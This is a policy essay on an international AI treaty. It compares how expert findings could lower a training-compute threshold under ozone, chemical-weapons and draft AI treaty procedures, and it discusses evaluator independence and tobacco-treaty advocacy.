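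In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their laboratories with access similar to that of employees. Kalkar and colleagues report that disputes over publishing the findings have already put the evaluators' independence at risk. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that a checker is independent only if the company neither pays nor has authority over them, even when they work in its building. They add that outsiders at most laboratories can warn or publish but cannot stop anything. Being unable to stop a laboratory matters less for an expert body, which leaves such decisions to regulators, but the body must be free to publish.

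To stop companies from withholding evidence, Kalkar and colleagues propose that evaluators write down what they need before testing starts. If the company objected and they could not agree, an arbitrator would make a binding decision. Evaluators could also report that they had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so a company could not pass by withholding it. An expert body could start reporting insufficient evidence in this way immediately. Binding arbitration would be harder to arrange internationally, because each treaty party would have to pass a law requiring its companies to obey the arbitrator.

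Kalkar and colleagues note that from 2028 Illinois will require large developers to undergo yearly audits by people who are financially independent of them. The parties to a treaty could agree to share the results of such audits with the expert body, giving it evidence from inside the companies without sending international staff into their offices.

### A small community with similar views

Disclosure forms can reveal experts' shareholdings but are a poor guide to their beliefs. Kalkar and colleagues cite research by Bogen and others, who found that evaluators and company staff often know each other socially and think alike about the risks of AI, and who warned of an ideological "monoculture". The proposals for independent oversight also come from a small circle. Trager helped to write both the Oxford proposal and the paper on auditing. Bengio, who has a leading role in both existing assessments,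 is also among the auditing paper's many co-authors. Some of its other co-authors work for organisations that evaluate AI models and could gain from a larger market for audits.

None of this makes their arguments wrong, and a young field will always have few specialists. But people who read the same papers and move between the same institutions may not notice an assumption they all share. Kalkar and colleagues think the field pays too much attention to catastrophic risks and too little to everyday harm. They have their own viewpoint, and two of them work for an evaluation company. Dangerous abilities would also be the experts' proper subject under the Example Treaty. But the criticism is still useful, because such a body would need some members who doubt that the dangers are large.

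Deciding how many doubters to appoint is difficult. Equal numbers on each side could make a fringe opinion look as if half of scientists held it, while a single sceptic might have no influence. The IPCC avoids quotas for opinions by asking authors to report any rival view that has significant scientific support. That works less well for AI, where much of the evidence is new or unpublished and experts disagree about what counts as support.

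Procedures can catch some shared errors without anyone classifying people by their beliefs. Kalkar and colleagues would require evaluators to record their methods before seeing any results, which makes it harder to adjust a test until it gives the expected answer. They also suggest checking evaluators' skills with simulated cases mixed into their ordinary work, as forensic laboratories can do with analysts. An expert body could add reviewers from fields such as aviation safety or epidemiology, who have no friends in AI to protect. Kalkar and colleagues concede that nobody yet knows how to manage political and ideological conflicts as reliably as financial ones.

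### One candidate under three sets of rules

Suppose the experts advising the parties to the Example Treaty have to report whether models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations have become dangerous. One candidate used to run tests for dangerous abilities at a leading AI laboratory. She left fourteen months ago and now teaches at a university. She still owns shares in the laboratory, which she cannot readily sell because the company is private. If the report led the parties to lower the threshold, the laboratory would face more reviews and her shares might lose value.

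Under the IPCC's rules, her old job would not count against her because it has ended, but her shares would, and she would have to declare them. The Bureau members responsible for the report would look for a way to resolve the conflict, but she can't sell the shares, and if she sat out the discussion of the threshold, the body would lose her expertise on the one subject it wanted her for. The Bureau could then refer her case to the conflict-of-interest committee, which could admit her for her unique contribution but would have to explain why publicly. The parties would then have the benefit of her knowledge and know about her shares. But in a field with so few specialists, many candidates could call their contribution unique, and the exception might become routine.

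The IPCC's conflict-of-interest policy does not cover contributing authors, whom lead authors may enlist to supply material for a chapter. An expert could therefore contribute without filling in the disclosure form.

The Oxford proposal would leave her position unclear. It bars people from the central committee if they currently work for a company or government or earn significant consulting fees from one. It expressly allows former employees but does not mention shares. The UN's digital technology office, which would screen candidates, would have to decide whether owning shares counted as a continuing tie to industry. If the office decided it did not, she could join the committee with the approval of 27 states. Some states might vote against her because of her nationality.

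If the office ruled against her, the central committee could still appoint her to one of the three places for experts with industry ties in the working group on risks. The parties would benefit from her experience, while people without such ties wrote the main report. But the limit of three would curb her influence less than it appears to, because the working groups decide by consensus and one determined member can block agreement.

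Under a strict cooling-off rule, nobody would have discretion over individual cases. Such a rule might bar anyone who has worked for an AI developer, or owned shares in one, within the past two years. The two-year period has a precedent in carbon markets, where the standard-setter ICVCM (2026) counts representing or lobbying for an interest as relevant if it happened within the previous two years. If only her job mattered, the candidate could join in ten months, but because she still owns the shares, her two years would not begin until she sold them.

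No official could bend this rule for a friend, and a suspicious government could check compliance by comparing two dates. But much of the knowledge that made an expert valuable would be out of date by the time she was eligible. Kalkar and colleagues put the average gap between model releases at leading laboratories at about two months, so roughly a dozen new models could appear during a two-year wait.

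A better compromise would be to divide roles as *Frontier AI Auditing* does. The candidate could explain how laboratories run their tests, suggest evidence to request and comment on drafts, with her shares listed in a public register. Experts without shares would write the finding and vote on it. Brundage and colleagues recognise that a lead auditor could end up lending its name to work done mostly by a subcontractor, so they suggest making lead auditors sign their findings, a practice that research has linked to better results in financial audits.

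## How could expert findings change what the treaty requires?

Suppose the experts advising the parties to the Example Treaty find that developers can now achieve with 10^25 operations what used to take 10^26. Whether and how quickly the annex's limit comes down from 10^26 depends on the effect the treaty gives the experts' report. The table lists six possible links between a finding and the rules, from weakest to strongest.

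| Link | What happens to the limit of 10^26 |
|---|---|
| The parties may ignore the report | Nothing, unless a government takes up the matter |
| The parties must discuss it | It goes on the agenda of the next conference |
| The parties vote on a change | It falls if enough of them agree |
| A change stands unless someone objects | It falls if every party stays silent |
| A change takes effect at once, subject to a veto | It falls immediately but may go back up |
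| The finding itself creates a duty | It falls without any decision by governments |

The two existing AI assessments have at most the weakest kind of link between expert findings and treaty requirements. An early draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), would have required more of governments. It proposed banning systems trained with more than 10^24 operations and regulating those trained with more than 10^21. The parties would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the limits, but the articles on reviewing them don't specify what majority is needed to change them. The parties would probably seek consensus, and a single government could then hold up a change for years, much as Russia has done in the talks on autonomous weapons.

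Miotti also gives the job of adjusting the limits to an international agency, which the parties would still have to negotiate. The draft leaves open who would prevail if the agency wanted a lower limit and the conference did not.

### How the ozone treaty tightens its limits

The Montreal Protocol requires its parties to discuss their controls on ozone-depleting substances and lets them vote on those controls. Article 6 obliges the parties to assess the controls at least every four years, according to *The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel Primer* from the UN Environment Programme's Ozone Secretariat. At least a year before each assessment, the parties must convene panels of experts, who have a year to report.

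Governments nominate the 18 to 22 members of the technology panel and jointly appoint them for up to four years at a time. After that, governments have little control over what the panel writes. Members accept no instructions, drafts stay within the panel and its committees, and governments do not approve the wording line by line as they do at the IPCC. The panel "does not recommend policy". It might report which substitutes exist for a chemical and what they cost, and the parties decide whether to cut production faster. Governments keep some influence because a member who wants another term needs a new government nomination.

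The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Article 2* sets out the procedure for tightening a limit. The secretariat must circulate a proposal at least six months before the meeting that will consider it. The parties first try to reach consensus. If they fail, a two-thirds majority of those present and voting can adopt the change, provided it includes a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others. No parliament has to ratify the decision. It binds every party, including those that voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after the official notice.

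The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol* shows that the parties have used this procedure repeatedly since 1990. Some of the changes closely resemble a new compute threshold. In 1995, for example, the parties lowered one number from 3.1 to 2.8 in the formula that limits the use of hydrochlorofluorocarbons, a family of refrigerants. They based the decision on the assessments that Article 6 requires, according to the Secretariat's *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties*.

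Even after a vote, these changes took more than seven months to become binding:

| Adopted | In force | Days |
|---|---|---|
| 29 June 1990 | 7 March 1991 | 251 |
| 7 December 1995 | 5 August 1996 | 242 |
| By 9 November 2018 | 21 June 2019 | 224 |

The dates come from the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990) and two United Nations notices, both titled *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996 and 2018). The wait exceeded six months each time because the period starts with the official notice, which in 2018 came 42 days after the meeting ended.

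The protocol's first voting rule favoured the biggest users, because a two-thirds majority also had to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption of the controlled substances. An amendment published by the UNEP Ozone Secretariat later replaced that condition with the present one. An AI treaty could copy either rule, with computing power in place of consumption. The United States has about three-quarters of the computing power in the largest known AI clusters, so under the old rule it would be the only country that could block a change by itself. Under the present rule, neither the United States nor China could block a change alone. Most countries would presumably prefer the present rule, but a treaty that the United States might join would probably need something closer to the old one.

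The ozone treaty's technology panel studies substitutes, so governments that vote to restrict a chemical know what industry can use instead. An AI treaty would lack this help. The nearest substitute for a large training run is a better algorithm, and better algorithms make a compute threshold go out of date.

### Silence as consent in the chemical weapons treaty

*Article XV* of the Chemical Weapons Convention allows some changes to pass without a vote. Any party can propose a change to an annex if it concerns only administrative or technical matters. The head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the treaty, has 60 days to evaluate the proposal. The Executive Council, a smaller group of member states, must make a recommendation within 90 days. If it recommends the change and no party objects within another 90 days, the change passes, and it normally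 takes effect 180 days after the official notice.

A proposal that draws an objection goes to the next conference of all the parties. Under Article VIII of the convention, two-thirds of those voting can adopt it there if the parties cannot reach consensus. The main text is far harder to change, because a single negative vote defeats an amendment.

Governments could disagree about whether a change is technical, since a compute threshold is a policy choice as well as a number. The chemical treaty largely avoids this dispute by stating that all changes to its lists of chemicals go through the annex procedure. The Example Treaty would need a similar sentence about the 10^26 limit, or a government that disliked a change could insist on a full amendment.

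The lists of chemicals stayed the same from 1997 to 2020. *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* (Kelle, 2022) recounts that published sources had accused Soviet scientists of investigating unlisted nerve agents, known as novichoks, that were more toxic than the listed ones. The OPCW took up the matter only after an attacker used such an agent against a former Russian spy and his daughter in Salisbury, England, in March 2018. The same chemical killed someone nearby that summer. Britain blamed Russia, which denied any involvement.

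The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of these chemicals on 16 October 2018. According to the Canada Treaty Series' *Amendments to the Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling* (2023), the Executive Council backed the proposal 90 days later, on 14 January 2019. One party objected, so the decision went to the conference in November. The Arms Control Association's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals* reports that Russia had opposed the proposal but changed its position once the others accepted its plan to list further chemicals. The conference adopted both proposals on 27 November 2019.

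The changes took effect on 7 June 2020, as OPCW (2019) had announced, 600 days after the first proposal and 826 days after the attack in Salisbury. Without an objection, they could have taken effect about 360 days after the proposal, so the objector gained roughly eight months of delay and a chance to bargain. The bargain made the list longer, but a government that objected to a lower compute threshold might demand an exemption for its own companies.

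Experts had less influence on the outcome than the word "technical" suggests. The detailed advice on new nerve agents from the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board is dated 3 July 2019, more than eight months after the three governments made their proposal. Only a party can start the annex procedure, so experts need a government to sponsor their findings. The Example Treaty could remove that obstacle by letting the expert body submit a proposal itself.

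The convention bans the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon, listed or not, so novichok attacks were illegal even though the lists were outdated. Lawyers call this rule the general-purpose criterion. Kelle recommends that the parties consider reaffirming and clarifying it because lists alone cannot cover everything a general ban is meant to cover.

### Drafts that give technical staff their own powers

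The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, published a draft agreement in November 2025 that would allow much faster changes. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs of more than 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. The paper describes these thresholds as best guesses that need further study.

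The draft also has a general ban on developing superintelligence, like the chemical treaty's ban on all toxic weapons. It would be harder to apply, because laboratories can identify a nerve agent from a sample, but Scher and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can confidently predict what a new AI system will be able to do before its developers train it. The treaty therefore has to rely more on its numerical limits, which makes keeping them up to date more important.

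Expert findings would change the treaty's requirements through a Coalition Technical Body, led by a director-general. Ordinarily, the director-general would propose a change and the Executive Council would decide. The council would at first consist only of the United States and China. If "inaction poses a security risk", however, the director-general could lower a threshold immediately. That change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it, and either country could block approval.

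A government could therefore end an emergency change by doing nothing, whereas doing nothing under the chemical treaty lets a change through. Each council member can also veto any of the technical body's decisions, so a member could presumably cancel the emergency change before the thirty days were up. The article on the technical body does not settle whether the director-general could reissue the change on day 31.

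Scher and colleagues want changes to the treaty to need the approval of only a few countries, because this makes it quicker to modify. They also argue that this reflects which countries hold power, since the United States and China lead in AI. The other parties would have to comply with each new threshold without voting on it, though the council could invite some of them to join its discussions or make them members.

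Besides providing expertise, the technical body would keep a list of permitted training methods, refuse training runs if developers withheld data, and order a pause if monitoring showed "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors". Under the draft, anyone who exceeds one of the body's limits without permission is presumed to be trying to create superintelligence, and coalition members could respond with sanctions or, ultimately, by disrupting the project. An emergency change to a limit could therefore bring a previously lawful project under this presumption overnight.

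Scher and colleagues list precedents for each part of their agreement, but none of those for the technical body gives one official the power to change a treaty limit alone. The closest examples come from domestic law. Scholefield and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act lets the EU AI Office revise the Act's compute threshold, while President Biden's order gave that power to the Secretary of Commerce and the vetoed Californian bill gave it to a state agency. All three answer to a government that can replace their leaders or change the law, whereas an international director-general would answer to governments that might disagree with each other.

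A related draft treaty accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Article III of the draft provides for an International Superintelligence Agency, whose director-general would have the same thirty-day power. The agency's Executive Council would have 15 members, made up of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states. If they could not agree within 24 hours on whether to keep an emergency change, a simple majority of those voting would decide. Ten members make a quorum, so as few as six votes could be enough, and the United States and China could both be outvoted.

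The Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which Scholefield and colleagues proposed, has the strongest link between expert findings and treaty obligations. National AI safety institutes would set the compute threshold, decide how to calculate it and revise it when necessary. They would also test models during development. If they found that a model posed an unacceptable risk, the parties would have to make its developer pause. Governments would enforce the pause, as the institutes would have no power to compel a company themselves.

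The treaty doesn't specify what would happen if two institutes disagreed. Scholefield's group recognises that an institute may get the deepest access only to models developed in its country, so the others would have to trust its results. A government that wanted to protect a national company could pressure its institute, and foreign institutes might not know enough to contradict the institute's findings.

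### What counts as a finding?

Experts need to know exactly what they must prove if their finding automatically stops a project, whereas a report that governments only discuss can be tentative. "Unacceptable risk" is too vague a standard for an automatic stop, because how much risk to accept is a political decision.

The parties to the Example Treaty could decide in advance how test results would lower the training limit. The annex might name a test, set a pass mark and state that the limit will fall to whatever amount of training produced a model that passed. The experts would then only have to run the test and report the result.

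Scholefield and colleagues describe Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. For example, a model that answers biology questions well may not be able to help a novice make a weapon. Righetti recommends tests that would persuade policymakers beyond doubt, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could create a bioweapon. Such a trial would take a long time. A duty triggered automatically by an expert finding would therefore save time after the finding but might lose much of it beforehand, because everyone with something at stake would demand stronger proof.

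The treaty could instead put the burden of proof on developers, as Miotti and Wasil have argued. Developers would have to provide evidence that a model was safe, as companies in other high-risk industries commonly do, and experts would not have to prove that it was dangerous. Ideally, Miotti and Wasil would require developers to explain how a model reaches its conclusions, but they concede that nobody can do this yet.

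### From 10^26 to 10^25 under four procedures

The Example Treaty shows how much the choice of procedure matters. Experts publish their finding about 10^25 operations on day 0, and the parties want to lower the limit to that number. The table lists the steps under four procedures. Figures marked with an asterisk are assumed, and the other periods come from the treaties and drafts, with six months counted as 182 days. The table also assumes that the yearly conference falls on the first day the rules allow and that the chemical treaty's official notice is sent immediately.

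| Procedure | Steps, in days | New limit applies | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote, as in the Montreal Protocol | 30* to draft a proposal, 182 of notice before the vote, 42* to send the official notice, 182 to take effect | Day 436 | More than a third of those voting, or half of either the developing countries or the others |
| No objection, as in the Chemical Weapons Convention | 30* to draft a proposal, 90 for the council, 90 for objections, 180 to take effect | Day 390 | One party can force a vote, and more than a third of those voting can then defeat the change |
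| Immediate change, as in the draft by Scher and colleagues | 2* for the director-general to decide | Day 2, but only until day 32 without the council's approval | The United States or China |
| Automatic duty, with the test in the annex | None | Day 0 | No government, except by breaking the treaty |

The procedure without objections is only 46 days faster than a vote. If one party objected and the conference took as long as it did over novichoks, the new limit would not apply until day 630. Waiting periods take up most of the time in both older treaties, and the parties can shorten the last one. Reducing it to 30 days would bring the vote down to 284 days and the procedure without objections to 240. But the vote could take up to a year longer if the finding just missed the deadline for a yearly conference.

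Algorithms would keep improving during the wait. Scher and colleagues cite research from 2024 suggesting that the number of operations needed for a given level of ability falls to a third every year. At that rate, the ability that took 10^25 operations on day 0 would take only 2.7 × 10^24 by day 436:

10^25 ÷ 3^(436/365) ≈ 2.7 × 10^24

The new limit would thus be almost four times too high on the day it took effect. After 630 days it would be nearly seven times too high. Parties that choose a slow procedure should therefore set the limit well below the experts' latest figure, or agree on a schedule that lowers it every year without a new vote. A sudden advance could still leave the scheduled limits too high. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, is estimated to have alone cut the operations needed by a factor of about seven.

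Developers could also train models before the new rule applied. A hundred thousand chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second can finish a run of 10^25 operations in about 28 hours. Developers could complete one such run even in the two days that the director-general takes to decide, and hundreds in 436 days.

A cut-off date could prevent this rush. The Montreal Protocol let certain countries add the output of new factories to the baseline that set their production limits, but only if the factories were under construction or contracted before 16 September 1987, the day negotiators concluded the protocol. The Example Treaty could likewise exempt only training runs that began before the experts published their finding. Developers could still start later runs while the parties deliberated, but they would need a review before using the resulting models.

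Under the fastest procedures, a limit changes in law as soon as the director-general signs the order, but companies still have to wait for instructions from their national regulators. If regulators needed fourteen days to issue new orders, nearly half of the thirty-day period would be over before anything changed in a data centre. The waiting periods in the older treaties give governments time to issue these orders. A party to the Example Treaty could avoid most of the delay by passing a law in advance that adopts whatever number the annex contains.

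### What speed costs

A state that ratifies the Montreal Protocol agrees in advance to obey decisions it may vote against. Governments probably find this easier to accept because the power is narrow. The parties can vote to cut production of a chemical already on the lists, but to add a new chemical they must amend the protocol, and amendments bind only the states that ratify them. The Example Treaty could similarly allow quick changes to a compute threshold within a set range, say 10^24 to 10^26 operations. A change outside that range, or a new kind of restriction, would need approval from national parliaments.

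The draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gives the United States and China a veto and requires the other states to trust them. It would work well against a dangerous project in a third country. It would restrain an American or Chinese project for at most a month, because the government whose company faced the new limit could refuse to extend it. The version that accompanies the book removes this veto, which makes the two countries much less likely to join. In February 2026 the United States voted against appointing a UN panel with no power to impose requirements, so it seems very unlikely to let six other states decide how large a model Americans may train.

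A temporary limit would be more useful if it lasted until governments rejected it. An official could lower the threshold to 10^25, and the conference would have to meet and vote within 120 days. If it reached no decision, the lower limit would remain. A government that wanted the old limit back would have to ask for it openly and find enough others to agree. The leading AI powers would still have to consent to this arrangement, but they might find a decision by all the parties, under a voting rule they had negotiated, easier to accept than one by an official they cannot control.

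Faster procedures also make it harder to hold anyone accountable. If the parties vote for a limit that proves needlessly strict, companies and voters know which governments to blame. If an expert finding triggers such a limit automatically, each government can blame the experts, who can reply that they only ran the test. That reply is reasonable if the parties wrote a precise test, but much weaker if the experts had to decide what counted as a "security risk".

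Giving experts more power also gives companies more reason to try to capture them. Under the Montreal rules, a company that wanted to keep the limit at 10^26 would have to win over more than a third of the voting governments, or half of one group. Under the chemical treaty's rules, one friendly government could delay the change by months. Under an automatic duty, the company would need to influence only the people who run the test, many of whom may own shares in AI developers or hope to work for one. Companies can lobby governments too, so voting only reduces the danger of capture, but it forces them to lobby more people, and some of that lobbying happens in public.

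Governments would fight over the appointments too. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China must agree on the director-general, so a quarrel could leave the post empty and nobody able to use the emergency power. The book's version requires two-thirds of the votes, so six of the 15 council members could block any candidate. The parties could make the post less valuable by having a body of experts publish the finding and a different official decide whether to lower the limit. A government that captured the official would still face a published finding that contradicted the official's decision.

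Capture is hardest to detect when experts fail to report something. If the limit falls only after a finding, timid or compromised experts can keep it high by calling for more research, and outsiders have no false statement to expose. The parties could instead have the limit fall every year unless the experts report that a higher one is still safe. Anyone who wanted to protect a developer would then have to defend that claim in writing, with evidence that other scientists could check. The drawback is that honest but uncertain experts would restrict some harmless models.

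## What does an advocacy body do for a treaty once it is signed?

If a country signed the Example Treaty but never ratified it, or ratified it but passed no law, a lower threshold in the treaty's annex would change nothing there. An advocacy body therefore first works to win ratifications and help write national laws. It then tracks compliance, publishes alternatives to governments' own reports, raises money for poorer states and resists industry at treaty meetings. Campaigners have done all six jobs for the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control (FCTC), which commits its parties to measures such as advertising bans, smoke-free public places, health warnings on packets and tobacco taxes.

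### Three organisations behind one treaty

The World Health Organization (WHO) hosted the negotiations. Its member states adopted the convention on 21 May 2003, and it entered into force on 27 February 2005 (WHO FCTC Secretariat, *WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control*). WHO houses the convention's secretariat but has no legal authority over the convention, whose parties make decisions at their own conference (McInerney, 2018, *The WHO FCTC and global governance*). The campaigners' alliance is separate from both WHO and the convention.

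| Organisation | Who created it | Main work on tobacco | Whom it answers to |
|---|---|---|---|
| WHO | Its member states | Estimates tobacco use, recommends policies, trains officials | The World Health Assembly |
| Convention Secretariat | The parties, through the treaty | Prepares conferences, collects parties' reports, gives technical help | The conference of the parties |
| Global Alliance for Tobacco Control (until 2022, the Framework Convention Alliance) | Campaign groups, with early help from WHO | Lobbies governments, coordinates campaigners, watches the industry | Its members, through an elected board |

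WHO supplies most of the expertise, but it takes sides, so it isn't an expert body in the sense used here. Shipton's *Building Effective Coalitions for the Pandemic Accord* recounts how Gro Harlem Brundtland, WHO's head during the negotiations, pressed governments for strong rules.

### How the alliance formed and who pays for it

Campaign groups created the alliance in 1999 and gave it a formal structure in 2003, according to Rae-Ferat and Chapman's *The Framework Convention Alliance Rebrands as the Global Alliance for Tobacco Control*. *State Support*, a commentary on global health networks, notes that states funded WHO in the 1990s to help set up the alliance, which would coordinate non-governmental organisations in the talks. Action on Smoking and Health, an American group, then ran the alliance's office for seventeen years. More than 500 organisations from over 100 countries eventually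 joined.

The Global Alliance for Tobacco Control is small for a body with such a wide remit. Its *Annual Report 2022* (2025) lists eight staff, three of them regional coordinators. The outgoing board had one seat for each of WHO's six regions and three at-large seats. Funders that year included Cancer Research UK, the Norwegian Cancer Society and the Canadian government, and the executive director warned that many of the alliance's functions might be at risk without steadier funding. Canada is also a party to the convention, so the alliance takes money from a government whose compliance it monitors. It is stricter about the tobacco industry, and even its auditors have declared that they have no links to tobacco companies.

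### What it did in the negotiations

Governments negotiated the convention in six rounds between 2000 and 2003. Shipton estimates that 34% to 39% of the delegations had no lawyer or diplomat with experience of treaty-making. The alliance supplied the missing expertise through seminars, technical briefings and suggested wording. Its members lobbied delegates in the corridors, published a newsletter every morning and unveiled a "death clock" that counted tobacco deaths.

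China, Germany, Japan, Russia and the United States did not support the convention, and some governments that wanted a weak text put tobacco company representatives on their delegations. Shipton attributes the treaty's unexpected strength to a coalition of WHO officials, sympathetic governments and campaigners who agreed on the evidence and the aim. Gregory Jacob, an American delegate who disagreed with many of the alliance's positions, later wrote that the campaigners had "exerted tremendous influence". His assessment is stronger evidence than the alliance's own account because he had little reason to flatter them.

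### From signature to national law

Before the signing deadline for the WHO tobacco convention in 2004, campaigners from the Framework Convention Alliance went door to door at countries' UN missions in New York. The alliance then held workshops in all six WHO regions and gave small grants to groups lobbying for ratification in their own countries. The convention needed 40 ratifications and entered into force 21 months after its adoption. The Council of Europe's AI convention has been open for signature for longer than that and has one of the five ratifications it needs. The alliance's work explains at most part of the difference, because WHO and many health ministries were also pressing for ratification.

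National laws come more slowly, and local groups that know the ministries do most of the work. *Impact of the WHO FCTC on tobacco control*, a study of stakeholders' views in 12 countries, found that stakeholders in several countries said progress would have been slower without the stronger presence of civil society. Kenya, Brazil and Pakistan had involved campaigners during the negotiations and passed strong policies after ratifying. In Ghana, the alliance supported a project to promote tobacco taxes, and in 2022 the country passed a new excise law and revised its cigarette taxes. The alliance lists this among the project's results, though the timing alone doesn't show whether Ghana would have acted anyway.

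A ratified treaty also gives campaigners a legal argument. In September 2022 Uruguay's president issued a decree changing the rules on plain cigarette packaging, and said that the tobacco industry had asked for the change. A Uruguayan medical society argued in court that the decree violated the tobacco convention, and the court suspended the decree. Campaigners could use the Example Treaty in the same way if a government exempted a favoured developer from review, but only in countries whose courts accept such arguments.

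### Checking on governments

The tobacco convention has no inspectors. Parties report on themselves every two years, and 129 of 183 did so in 2025, according to the WHO FCTC Secretariat's *Global progress in implementation of the WHO FCTC* (2025). Of those, 90% said they had a comprehensive set of tobacco laws. The 54 parties that did not report may well have done worse.

Governments tried to set up a voluntary system for parties to review each other's progress, but too few volunteered for it to start. The Global Alliance for Tobacco Control's *Summary Policy Recommendations for COP11 Agenda Items* (2025) urged the November 2025 conference to drop the scheme and reconsider a mandatory review of every party.

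Campaigners have also assessed the treaty themselves, in a report that ASH Canada published in May 2025 with the endorsement of 57 groups. *Report Reveals that Tobacco Control Treaty Progress is Slipping* (Hagen, Bhatt and colleagues) calls it the first independent analysis of the treaty's overall implementation, which means it took twenty years to appear. Governments had aimed to cut the rate of tobacco use by 30% between 2010 and 2025, equivalent to roughly 240 million fewer users. The report projected a shortfall of 95 million, so the world would achieve about three-fifths of the planned reduction.

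The official figures are just as bad. *Contribution and impact of implementing the WHO FCTC*, by the WHO FCTC Secretariat and WHO, finds 59 parties likely to meet the target and 100 off track, with too little data on the rest. The campaigners' report therefore contributed mostly publicity and demands rather than new facts. A rival report is most useful when governments have something to hide, which is less common with smoking rates than with weapons.

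### Raising money

The alliance cites a 2018 estimate that the world was spending $27.4 billion too little to carry out the tobacco convention. It can't raise that much itself, so it teaches local groups to lobby their own finance ministries, beginning with pilot projects in Senegal and Uganda. It also promotes tobacco taxes, which bring in revenue and discourage smoking. The parties themselves approved an investment fund, but it was meant to yield at most $2 million for the conference's work and was still not operating in late 2025.

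Philanthropists have given far more. According to McInerney, Bloomberg Philanthropies and the Gates Foundation had contributed about $1 billion by 2018. McInerney considers this funding essential to the convention's success, but thinks other treaties might not be able to match it. Much of the money supported a package of policies that WHO had drawn from six of the convention's articles. Some parties and the Secretariat worried about WHO's decision to prioritize those six.

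### Article 5.3

Article 5.3 of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control obliges parties to protect their tobacco policies from the industry's "vested interests", commercial or otherwise, by means consistent with their own laws. The negotiators had seen industry interference first-hand. *Global Health Governance and the Commercial Sector* (Weishaar, Collin and colleagues, 2012) uses internal company documents to study how the industry had tried to influence the convention.

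Under the article, some governments disclose their meetings with tobacco companies or give officials a code of conduct for those meetings. The conference of the parties excludes anyone with links to the industry, and journalists must declare that they have none. McInerney notes that in 2017 a UN council encouraged UN agencies to adopt similar policies. WHO has, by contrast, collaborated with food and alcohol companies.

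The alliance helps enforce the rule by exposing breaches. When Philip Morris International, a cigarette maker, held a stake in Medicago, a Canadian developer of a Covid-19 vaccine, more than 100 of the alliance's member groups backed a campaign against the investment. The alliance credits the campaign with persuading WHO to reject the vaccine for global distribution, and Philip Morris was out of the project by December 2022. A strict rule can also have drawbacks, since WHO turned down a vaccine during a pandemic because a cigarette maker owned part of the company.

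Many governments apply the article loosely. Only a quarter of the parties that reported in 2025 mentioned significant progress on it, and 44% had measures to limit unnecessary contact between officials and the industry. The article also works poorly when a government owns a tobacco company. China attends the conference as a party, but its state monopoly accounts for 46% of global cigarette sales, according to GSTHR (2025), a project that promotes alternatives to smoking.

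### Has any of this reduced smoking?

In February 2025 the head of the Convention Secretariat, Adriana Blanco Marquizo, said that the world had an estimated 118 million fewer tobacco users than in 2005, according to Health Policy Watch's *On 20th Anniversary of Framework Convention*. Her figure compares two years, but others soon presented the difference as an effect of the treaty. Al Majalla's *There is still more we can do to fight the tobacco epidemic* attributed the fall "largely" to the convention, and Hagen and colleagues wrote that the treaty had reduced the number of tobacco users by 118 million.

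The figure cannot support this, because smoking was already falling in many countries before they ratified, and incomes, prices and public awareness all changed over those twenty years. The figure is also uncertain. GSTHR points to earlier WHO estimates of 1.3 billion users in 2005 and 1.25 billion in 2022, a fall of only about 50 million. The change in the rate of use is clearer. Using a model that combines national surveys, WHO estimates that the average rate across the parties fell from 26.2% of people aged 15 or over in 2005 to 17.4% in 2024.

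Two studies tried to separate the treaty's effect from the existing trend, and they reached opposite conclusions. *Impact of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control* (Hoffman, Poirier and colleagues, 2019) used figures on cigarettes smoked per adult in 71 countries from 1970 to 2015. It tested whether consumption fell faster after 2003 than the earlier trend implied, and whether it fell below a forecast based on each country's economy, politics and tobacco industry. Neither test found that the treaty had sped up the global decline. By 2013, adults in rich countries were smoking over 1,000 fewer cigarettes a year than forecast, but adults in poor and middle-income countries were smoking over 500 more. Hoffman and colleagues suggest that companies may have moved their marketing to countries with weaker rules.

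In *Reductions in smoking due to ratification of the Framework Convention* (2024), Paraje, Flores Muñoz and colleagues instead counted smokers under 25 and people aged 45 to 59 who had quit. They compared the ten years before and after ratification in each of 170 countries, and estimated that there were 24 million fewer young smokers and 2 million more quitters than if earlier trends had continued. The range for young smokers runs from 0.4 million to 47.6 million fewer, so the true effect could be close to zero. The number of young smokers fell 28% below the trend in the 23 countries that also raised tobacco taxes sharply, and 12% below it in countries that did not.

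| | Hoffman and colleagues | Paraje and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What they measured | Cigarettes per adult | Young smokers and older quitters |
| Starting point | 2003, with checks for other dates | Year each country ratified |
| China | Included; leaving it out did not change the global result | Analysed separately; youth smoking rose |
| Global result | No sign of a faster decline | Faster decline |
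| Where results were best | Rich countries | Poor countries, for young smokers |

Paraje and colleagues criticise the earlier study by Hoffman's group for using 2003 as the starting point, when few countries had ratified the treaty. But Hoffman's group had repeated the analysis from the year the treaty became binding on each country, and the result did not change. Paraje's objection to using trends that reach back to 1970 is stronger. However, Paraje's team relied on modelled data that smooth over gaps between surveys. Hoffman's group had built their own dataset because smoothing can hide the sudden changes they were looking for. Paraje's team did get similar results from the 65 countries with the best surveys.

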